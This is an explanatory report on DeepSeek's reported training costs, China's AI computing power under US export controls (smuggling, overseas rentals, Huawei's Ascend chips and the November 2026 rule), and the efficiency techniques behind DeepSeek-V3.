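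SemiAnalysis is "confident" only that hardware spending exceeds $500 million, which is under a third of its headline figure. It "believes" its chip counts, which include about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest would be H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis describes DeepSeek as having these on order, so some may not have arrived. It sells the detailed analysis to paying clients.

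heise's *DeepSeek*, a German report on the $1.6 billion estimate, gives a total of 60,000 chips, counting the A100s, which works out to about $27,000 per chip with its share of a server. Interconnects uses a market price of $30,000 for a single H100, so the unit cost is unsurprising, and the total depends almost entirely on the number of chips. Interconnects cites estimates ranging from the equivalent of 20,000 A100s up to 50,000, and the upper one also comes from Patel.

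Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise suspects that he counted three chips of the same generation, the H100, H800 and H20, as H100s. The H100 and H800 do the same amount of arithmetic per second, but the H20 does far less.

In September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100 chips, in a supplement to its R1 paper in *Nature*, CTV News reported. The supplement did not give the total number of chips DeepSeek has. American officials had claimed in June that DeepSeek also had large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

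Even if SemiAnalysis's chip count is right, it would not contradict the $5.576 million figure. DeepSeek could own 50,000 chips and train V3 on 2,048 of them for two months. SemiAnalysis was estimating the cost of a fleet used for many purposes over several years.

### Comparing like with like

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the fairest comparison, because Meta published its training GPU-hours and trained the model on a similar amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens. As the programmer Simon Willison noted, Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) adds that Meta used a better chip, the H100, and that Llama performed no better than V3.

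Almost all of this difference comes from V3 using only a small part of its weights for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion, so by Epoch's formula it needed about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also 11 times V3's total. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama's run would have cost $62 million. V3 therefore cost about a tenth as much as a comparable model, which is remarkable but far from a fiftieth.

Any lab that follows another saves money partly by training later. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls fourfold every year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it may fall tenfold. V3 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o came out. At those rates, a follower seven months behind would pay between a quarter and a half of what the leader paid, provided that the improvements reach the follower. Withholding weights protects the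 leader by delaying followers, but the delay also makes the leader's model cheaper to match.

Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison for o1, because the company has not published the model's training compute. Epoch AI instead compared o1 with R1 on test scores and prices. R1 scored lower than o1 on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported both scores, and it cost $2.20 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1. Epoch attributed most of the price difference to OpenAI's profit margins, so the prices are poor evidence of what either model cost to train.

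### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek reported an even lower training cost for R1, which it built from V3's base model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how the lab rewarded the model for correct final answers. During this training, an early version called R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics competition to 77.9%.

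DeepSeek itemised the cost of training R1 in an appendix to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours. Generating training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The $294,000 for R1 starts from a finished V3, so anyone without that model would have to pay for both, about $5.9 million in total. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* explained this clearly, but other outlets did not. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* presented the $294,000 as a refutation of Amodei's forecast that building a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* set it beside Sam Altman's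 statement that OpenAI's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. The counterpart to Altman's figure is the cost of training V3, the foundation model. TechSpot and CTV News also left out R1-Zero, reporting that R1 took 80 hours on 512 chips, which would cost only $82,000.

Outside evidence supports the R1 figure less strongly than the V3 figure. Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost, Epoch AI estimated the reasoning stage at about $1 million, more than three times DeepSeek's figure. The biggest uncertainty in that estimate was how many answers the model generated at each training step. Epoch assumed about 65,000, based on DeepSeek's earlier work. In a smaller experiment described in the same appendix, DeepSeek generated 512, so Epoch may have assumed too many.

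Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek didn't disclose R1's compute because doing so would reveal that it had more chips than people thought. The figure turned out to be small, so if it is accurate, they were wrong about this. Their explanation of why R1 was cheap was better supported. Reasoning training was new, so small amounts of compute still brought large gains, and they expected followers to take longer to catch up once the leaders scaled it up.

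### Four kinds of cost

Most of the dispute comes from treating four costs as one.

| Cost | What it covers | Estimate for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The run that produces the released model | $5.6 million for V3, plus $0.3 million for R1 |
| Experiments | Trial runs, abandoned models, synthetic data | $11–22 million for V3 (Interconnects); about $20–50 million at the shares Denain and Wu found at other companies |
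| Owning the cluster | Servers, electricity, data centres | $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to operate them (Patel and colleagues) |
| Staff | Researchers and engineers; 139 technical authors on V3 | Easily over $10 million a year (Interconnects) |

These figures can't be added together. The rent for a final run already includes a share of the owner's chip and electricity costs, so adding the price of the servers would count that share twice. DeepSeek also uses the cluster for other projects and will use it for later models.

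Interconnects based its estimate for experiments on a guess that they used two to four times the compute of the final run. Labs usually test ideas in thousands of small runs before committing to a large one. Even for Tülu 3, a post-training project at the American research institute Ai2, researchers trained about 1,000 versions before settling on a recipe.

Denain and Wu have better data, though not for DeepSeek. Z.ai and MiniMax had to disclose their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs made up an estimated 12.3% of the $216 million that Z.ai spent on computing for research and development over a year, and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6% of $5 billion. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, the cost of V3's final run implies that DeepSeek spent $25 million to $58 million on research computing in total.

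A state that wants to replicate an American model without its weights must pay for a final training run. It must also pay for experiments, though learning from the leader may spare it some of them. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence of this saving. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as expected of a company that learns from others, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% if its video models are excluded, though that is a low estimate. With only three companies and wide error bars, the size of the saving remains unknown.

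A major power doesn't have to own a cluster if somebody will rent it one. The chips for V3's run would cost about $61 million to buy at $30,000 each, but less than $6 million to rent for the time needed. Staff are harder to get at short notice. Interconnects estimated that only three to five other labs had implemented many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks well. It also argued that V3's headline cost could have been taken at face value if DeepSeek had published its training data and code along with the weights, because others could then have repeated the run without doing the research.

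A state that already has the people and can rent a few thousand chips might therefore match a V3-class model for tens of millions of dollars. Building and running a whole lab costs more, and Interconnects put a year of DeepSeek's operations at around $500 million. Any major power could afford that, or even SemiAnalysis's figure of $2.5 billion, so the differences between these figures do little to decide whether withholding weights from such a state is futile. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

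### Whether the price has risen since

V3 is now almost two years old, and companies rarely publish their training costs as DeepSeek did. For 2026 models, the most useful disclosure is DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which gives the number of active weights and the amount of training text for two models. Epoch's formula converts these figures into training compute.

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
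|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro needed about three times as much compute as V3. With the same chips and efficiency, pre-training it would take 7.9 million GPU-hours, or about $16 million at $2 an hour. This rough estimate excludes post-training, which has become more elaborate. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other domains, each with its own reinforcement learning stage, then merged them into one.

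Newspapers usually report a model's total number of weights, which is a poor measure of its training cost. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many weights as V3 but only 1.3 times as many active ones. Most of the increase in compute came from training on more than twice as much text. Moonshot's Kimi K3 therefore didn't necessarily cost the most to train, despite its record size.

V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to train than V3, and in DeepSeek's own tests its base model beat V3.2's base model on most benchmarks, though V3.2 is a later version of V3. So matching the frontier of late 2024 now takes less compute than it did then, even though keeping up with the advancing frontier takes more.

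Chinese companies still seem to pay much less than American ones to train models. The bank UBS estimated in July that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign models (Li, 2026, *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*). That is close to the cost ratio between V3 and Llama, but it's unclear how much of the spending on experiments the estimate includes.

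The largest American training runs use far more compute than V3 did. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10^26 FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 30 times as much compute as V3. At DeepSeek's efficiency and assumed rent, it would cost about $160 million, which a government could afford. But it would take four and a half years on the 2,048 chips that trained V3. Even with all 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and High-Flyer, and counting every H20 as a full H800, it would take over two months, during which neither company could use the chips for anything else.

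## Computing power under export controls

Many governments could pay for a training run on the scale of Grok-3, but they would also need the chips, which the United States has tried to keep from Chinese companies since 2022. How well these controls have worked is evidence about the second premise of the futility argument, that Chinese labs would stay close to American ones without American help.

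### The rules since October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and tools for making them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A chip needed a licence if it combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia's H800 stayed within the limit because its links were slower.

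On 17 October 2023, BIS replaced the limit on link speed with one on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Performance density is a chip's processing performance divided by its area, so slowing a chip's links no longer exempted it from the controls. That ended sales of the H800 to China, but the chips already there stayed. DeepSeek released V3, which it trained on H800s, 14 months after the ban.

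Nvidia's next chip for China was the weaker H20. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on it, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that this bought the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. They paid about $80,000 per H100 equivalent, compared with about $30,000 for an actual H100. The comparison slightly understates the H20's value, because the chip is better at running models than at training them, but it indicates how much Chinese companies will pay.

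In April 2025, the US Commerce Department required an export licence for Nvidia's H20 chip too. According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person, warning that the company would lose $5.5 billion, and in July Nvidia announced that it would get its licences. Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

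Much the same happened with the H200, a stronger chip that resembles the H100 but has faster memory. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing H200 licences case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The chips must pass a test in the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as effectively an export fee. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from IAPS, another think tank, calculates that up to 900,000 H200s or their equivalent could go to China, and that future American sales would raise this limit. But Beijing blocked H200 imports at the border to protect its own chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

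| Date | American rule | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips with high performance and fast links, and for chipmaking tools | The H800 |
| October 2023 | A limit on performance density; licences for Chinese-owned companies abroad | The H20; renting chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Licences for the very fast memory that AI chips need | Stockpiled and smuggled memory, slower Chinese memory |
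| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, which Washington agreed to grant from July | Smuggling and renting |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200 sales, which Beijing then blocked |
| November 2026 | Licences for large computing services abroad | Small rentals; existing services until February 2027 |

American labs keep their weights private mostly by choice, though one rule in this period covered weights directly. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule controlled exports of advanced models' weights and created a worldwide licensing system for chips. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it, including the control on weights, according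 to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can do per second. This measure leaves out memory, links between chips, and software, so it overstates how well Chinese chips perform.

| Route | Estimate in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China, to the end of 2025 | About 1.2 million, implied by Epoch AI's figures |
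| Smuggled, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Rented abroad | Probably 670,000 to 1 million |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| H200s that the US would allow in 2026 | Up to about 900,000, which Beijing blocked |

The first three rows add up to between 2.5 and 2.9 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a total of about 2.7 million, which one analyst got by counting chips, including rented ones. A colleague estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million. They did not share their numbers until both had finished, but the colleague calls the second method partly "vibes-based guessing" and admits that both totals could be wrong. If the figures are roughly right, smuggling and renting supplied more than half of China's computing power.

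Chinese industry looks stronger when chips are counted without adjusting for their speed. Chinese manufacturers delivered 1.65 million of the four million AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Nvidia delivered 2.2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. But Huawei made about half of the Chinese chips, and its processors have a fraction of the speed of Nvidia's best.

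Legal purchases have recently shifted to design and gaming graphics cards that fall just under the limits. Chinese firms bought more than a million of them for AI this year, according to 80,000 Hours. In October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered over three million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 cards, at a total list price of more than $35 billion (The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*). That is about twice what all Chinese buyers spent on the H20. None of the estimates above includes this order.

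### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips smugglers have brought into China. One adds up public allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips were diverted on the way to a lawful buyer. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of it from two cases. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. In the second, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

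Epoch's central guess is that reporters and prosecutors detect a quarter of all diversion, which alone would put the total above 1.1 million. Epoch then lowered its estimate to a median of 530,000 to account for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, since the Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers there.

For the other estimate, Epoch looked at the Chinese market where smuggled chips end up. Reselling them is not a crime in China, so dealers advertise and talk to journalists. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the volumes they reported and got about 700,000. The final figure of 660,000 combines the two estimates. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the intervals, 180,000 to 1.6 million for one and 230,000 to 2.3 million for the other, are so wide that they were almost bound to overlap.

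ChinaTalk's estimate, which extends an earlier one by CNAS, is 452,000 over the same two years. The two estimates differ more in the type of chip than in the number, because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Chip smuggling into China rises and falls in response to policy. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during the H20 ban, from April to July 2025. But after Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies could still rent the chips that stayed abroad, so they did not necessarily lose 80% of that computing power.

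### Renting chips abroad

The October 2023 rule required licences for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover computing sold as a service. BIS had earlier advised that a company selling computing capacity exports nothing, since it ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to China.

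According to 80,000 Hours, Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers there, and sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the finished model, which takes up far less space than the data.

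Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent from cloud providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 H100-equivalents, the amount reports suggest China uses, to nine million, the capacity that could be available for rent worldwide. It puts the likely figure near the lower end. ChinaTalk's simulation gives about one million.

Moonshot's overseas chips have drawn the most attention in Washington. In July, a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, Blackwell chips that the US bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios described the training only as likely, though the headline of *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) presents it as fact. Neither Moonshot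 nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

In November, Bloomberg reported that, according to documents filed with Beijing regulators, Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with B300s, also Blackwell chips, inside China for 432 million yuan (about $65 million). Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Even if the documents are genuine, they explain little about K3, because the contracts date from August, after K3's release. With the usual eight chips each, the servers would also hold only 256 chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on eight times as many, though slower ones. The price is more informative, since The Standard reports that it was about 350% above the going rate in the United States.

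### What Huawei can supply

Huawei's Ascend line is China's main alternative to Nvidia. The latest generation, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips. Since each Nvidia chip is about seven times as powerful on average, Huawei's chips would have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

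SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make millions of Ascend processors a month with at most 20,000 silicon wafers, under half of its advanced capacity at the end of 2025. A year ago it seemed that China couldn't make enough processors. Blablová and Rahman reported that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. American and Dutch controls also keep the best chipmaking machines from SMIC, so it packs about half as many transistors into the same area.

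Epoch AI now considers memory the bottleneck for Chinese AI computing power. Without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside it, an AI processor sits idle waiting for data. The US has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024 (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*), and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make it in quantity.

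| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM from a stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use HBM made in China. The stockpile will probably run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch expects its output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China's entire supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

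The shortage also affects what the chips can do. Huawei built the 950PR for the stage when a model reads a user's prompt, because that takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data movement. The 950DT has faster memory and is better suited to training, but Huawei did not plan to release it until the last quarter of 2026.

Training a large model means splitting it over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Huawei has made the most progress in connecting chips. In 2025 it introduced a system that joins 384 Ascend chips into one fast network, while Nvidia's largest comparable unit had 72. Blablová and Rahman put the bandwidth of Huawei's network at less than half that of Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, each of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips can exchange two terabytes a second with other chips, compared with 2.6 for Nvidia's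 new Rubin, but Rubin does arithmetic at least 17 times as fast.

Software is a less visible obstacle. Most AI code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which is 12 years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers complain that CANN is poorly documented and crashes often, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code. Partly because of this weak software, Chinese chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek's researchers tested Huawei's Ascend 910C and found that it performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100.

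In May 2025, BIS warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export regulations, because Huawei may have made them with American technology without a licence. The concern is plausible because TSMC is thought to have made more than two million Ascend processors for companies that concealed Huawei's involvement, according to Blablová and Rahman.

### Training on Ascend

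Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western chips. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024. Huawei has also trained language models on its own chips, but its published training runs used only several thousand of them. ByteDance and Tencent planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's to run finished models, which makes sense as long as they have enough Nvidia chips.

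The labs have made more serious attempts to use Chinese chips this year. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN, and both DeepSeek and Z.ai have worked with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train on their processors, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters.

Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for these efforts. He thinks the question is whether Huawei's systems can work reliably through a long training run. Kyle Chan of the American think tank Brookings said the real benchmark will now be models trained entirely on Chinese chips. No such model has yet come close enough to the frontier to settle the question.

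Huawei has promised to double performance with each of its next two generations of chips by 2028. SMIC's manufacturing will improve only slightly in that time, so most of the gain has to come from larger processors or from putting more of them in one package, both of which raise the number of defects. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and its manufacturer is improving faster than SMIC. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

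### What the ratios count

80,000 Hours estimates that the US has 16 times as much computing power as China and makes 50 times as much. The gap in what they have is smaller because much of China's computing power comes from American chips. 80,000 Hours expects that share to be about two-thirds by the end of 2027. Epoch's ratio of roughly 25 to 1 compares only Nvidia's output with Huawei's, so it leaves out chips from Google, AMD and smaller Chinese manufacturers.

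Epoch's figures roughly support a ratio of 16 to 1 for late 2026, if rented chips are counted in the country where they are located. Epoch puts the world's stock at the end of 2025 at about 22 million H100-equivalents and China's at about two million, so the rest of the world had about ten times as much as China. Nvidia will add about 23 million in 2026 and Huawei 880,000. If no more Nvidia chips entered China, the ratio would be about 15 to 1 by the end of the year. Counting a million rented H100-equivalents as Chinese would lower it to about 11 to 1.

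None of these ratios measures how much computing power goes into training. American companies need many of their chips to serve customers. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users in a week as ByteDance's chatbot has in a month. But dozens of Chinese developers share China's smaller stock of chips, so few can assemble a very large cluster.

Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose a Chinese lab has a sixteenth of an American lab's computing power, and the computing needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Dario Amodei thinks it may. The Chinese lab can match today's American model once that model's ability takes a sixteenth as much computing to reach, which happens after log 16 / log 10 = 1.2 years, or about 14 months. At the fourfold rate that SemiAnalysis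 cites, it takes two years. Both calculated times are somewhat too long, because the Chinese lab also gets more chips in the meantime.

The measured lag is six to eight months. At the tenfold annual rate, seven months corresponds to a ratio of only about 4 to 1 in computing power, so Chinese labs perform as if they had several times the computing power they actually have. Efficient training and distillation are the obvious explanations.

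### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's latest rule addresses the rental loophole. It sets its threshold at a "total processing performance" of 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so about 758 H100s reach the threshold. It takes only about 300 of the newer B300s.

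According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and to chips already installed in them, if the operator starts to provide that much computing to a company with a Chinese parent. It also covers computing provided through an intermediary, and it counts data centres that share workloads as one. Exporters must check who the data centre's customers are. Separately, shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, with exceptions for some American companies.

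Chinese companies can still rent less than the threshold, apparently in several unconnected data centres. This would help somewhat with running models, since each copy can work separately, but little with pre-training, where the chips have to work together. The rule therefore restricts training more than use.

The rule's legal basis is shaky. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as an apparent expansion of the powers that Congress gave BIS. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have granted such powers explicitly. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it had not become law when the rule came out. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule always prohibited these rentals, which will surprise data centres that relied on its earlier advice. VOA reports that BIS will judge applications from existing operators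 case by case, so some may continue after their deadline of 17 February 2027.

Companies reacted to the new rule within days. Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, the Financial Times reported. Bloomberg found that the region now has more computing capacity than it can use, which suggests that Chinese customers had been a large part of its data centres' business. Moonshot had already discussed leasing clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe, mainly to run its models, but the new rule applies there too.

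Reuters' sources expect delays at both Z.ai and Moonshot. Safeguards against distillation had already slowed Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which the company had hoped to release by the end of the year. The rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to one source in The Business Times. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. At that pace, Kimi K4 would be due around January 2027, but insiders forecast mid-2027, a delay of about six months. One of them said computing capacity within China could not make up for the loss of overseas chips.

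Triolo expects the rule to affect companies unevenly. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Chan thinks labs that have already adapted to Chinese chips will have a head start. He expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could leave Chinese companies less exposed to American restrictions later.

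### Failed controls or leaky ones

After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Huang and many others said that the export controls had failed, and the record seems to support them. Washington kept tightening the rules from 2022, yet the time Chinese labs took to match an American model fell from 14 months to eight or nine. If the controls were meant to keep China years behind, they have not done so.

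But the controls were far from complete during that period. DeepSeek had H800s, Huawei had a stockpile of foreign memory, and large-scale renting of computing power abroad went on openly until last month. The short lag is therefore poor evidence of what effect the controls would have if the US enforced them on every route.

Prices are better evidence that the controls have an effect. Moonshot allegedly paid four and a half times the American price for a server, which a company wouldn't do if it could easily get one elsewhere. The shortage also affects how labs serve customers. Days after launching Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot acknowledged complaints that the model was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW", according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. The article suggests this is one reason Chinese labs publish weights, since foreign companies with more chips can then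 run the models for them.

The controls explain only part of the shortage. China's AI companies earn far less than American ones and would buy fewer chips even in an open market. Beijing has also turned chips away. The 900,000 H200s that Washington was prepared to allow would have provided about as much computing power as Huawei's entire production this year, and would have increased China's stock at the end of 2025 by almost half. The Chinese government evidently thought that protecting its own chipmakers mattered more than the months its AI labs might have gained.

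On balance, the evidence suggests that the controls lengthen the lag and that leaks in them have kept it short. If so, the new rule should make Moonshot and Alibaba fall further behind than DeepSeek, which relies less on foreign data centres. This will be hard to test, because American labs tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. Chan suggests separating the two effects by looking at which releases slow down. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, so losing it should slow the smaller updates between flagships, while losing overseas chips should delay the flagships, which need new pre-training.

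K4's release date will therefore help test the insiders' forecast. A January release would be weak evidence, because existing data centres may serve Moonshot until mid-February. If K4 came out in the spring and was as strong as Moonshot's earlier flagships were in their time, the insiders would have been too pessimistic. Even they forecast a delay of only about half a year, and the compute-only estimates put China one to two years behind. Closing every route would therefore probably add months to the lag rather than many years.

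## Training more with fewer chips

Efficient training is one reason the lag is shorter than the chip shortage alone would suggest. DeepSeek-V3 is the best model to examine, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains how DeepSeek matched Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with an eleventh of the GPU-hours. Most of the saving came from doing less arithmetic per token. DeepSeek also had to keep the slow links between its H800s from cancelling out that saving.

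### How DeepSeek-V3 saves arithmetic and memory

Each layer of a language model processes a token in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step then transforms the result with a large block of weights. DeepSeek used a mixture of experts, which splits the large blocks into many small ones, called experts, and uses only a few per token. Most of V3's layers have 256 experts, plus one that every token passes through. The model scores how well each expert suits the token and uses the best eight.

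Epoch AI calculates that about 653 billion of V3's 671 billion weights are in those 256-expert groups. Leaving most experts idle therefore cuts the weights in use to 37 billion, or 5.5%. But a few experts tend to attract most of the tokens, while the rest learn little. Earlier developers added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score and, after every training step, lowers it for overused experts and raises it for underused ones.

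Multi-head latent attention saves memory. As a model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token, many times over in every layer. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the text and can fill a chip's memory. V3 keeps one compressed list per token and works out the keys and values from it as needed, which takes more arithmetic. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%. Epoch AI estimates that once a text passes about 5,000 tokens, attention in V3 takes as much computation as everything else, compared with about 50,000 tokens for Llama 3 70B. The method helps less with pre-training than with serving customers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out huge numbers of attempts.

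DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This doubles the speed in theory and saves memory, but 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range. If one value in a block is unusually large, scaling the block to fit it rounds the small values to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave every 128 values passing through the network their own scale. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. Moving the partial sums to 32-bit storage after every 128 products fixed that. DeepSeek kept sensitive parts, such as attention and the choice of experts, at higher precision. In trial runs on about a trillion tokens, the model's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

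### Working around slow links

A mixture of experts does little arithmetic but a lot of communication, because the experts are spread over many chips and each token has to reach the ones that process it. Epoch AI estimated how long this communication could have taken for V3. Each token is represented by a list of 7,168 two-byte numbers, which goes to eight experts in each of 58 layers. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes about 10^20 bytes. The 2,048 chips could each receive 50 gigabytes a second from other servers, so delivering the tokens would have taken 11 days. Collecting the results and repeating the exchange for the learning step would bring the total to several times that, possibly more than the 55 days that pre-training took.

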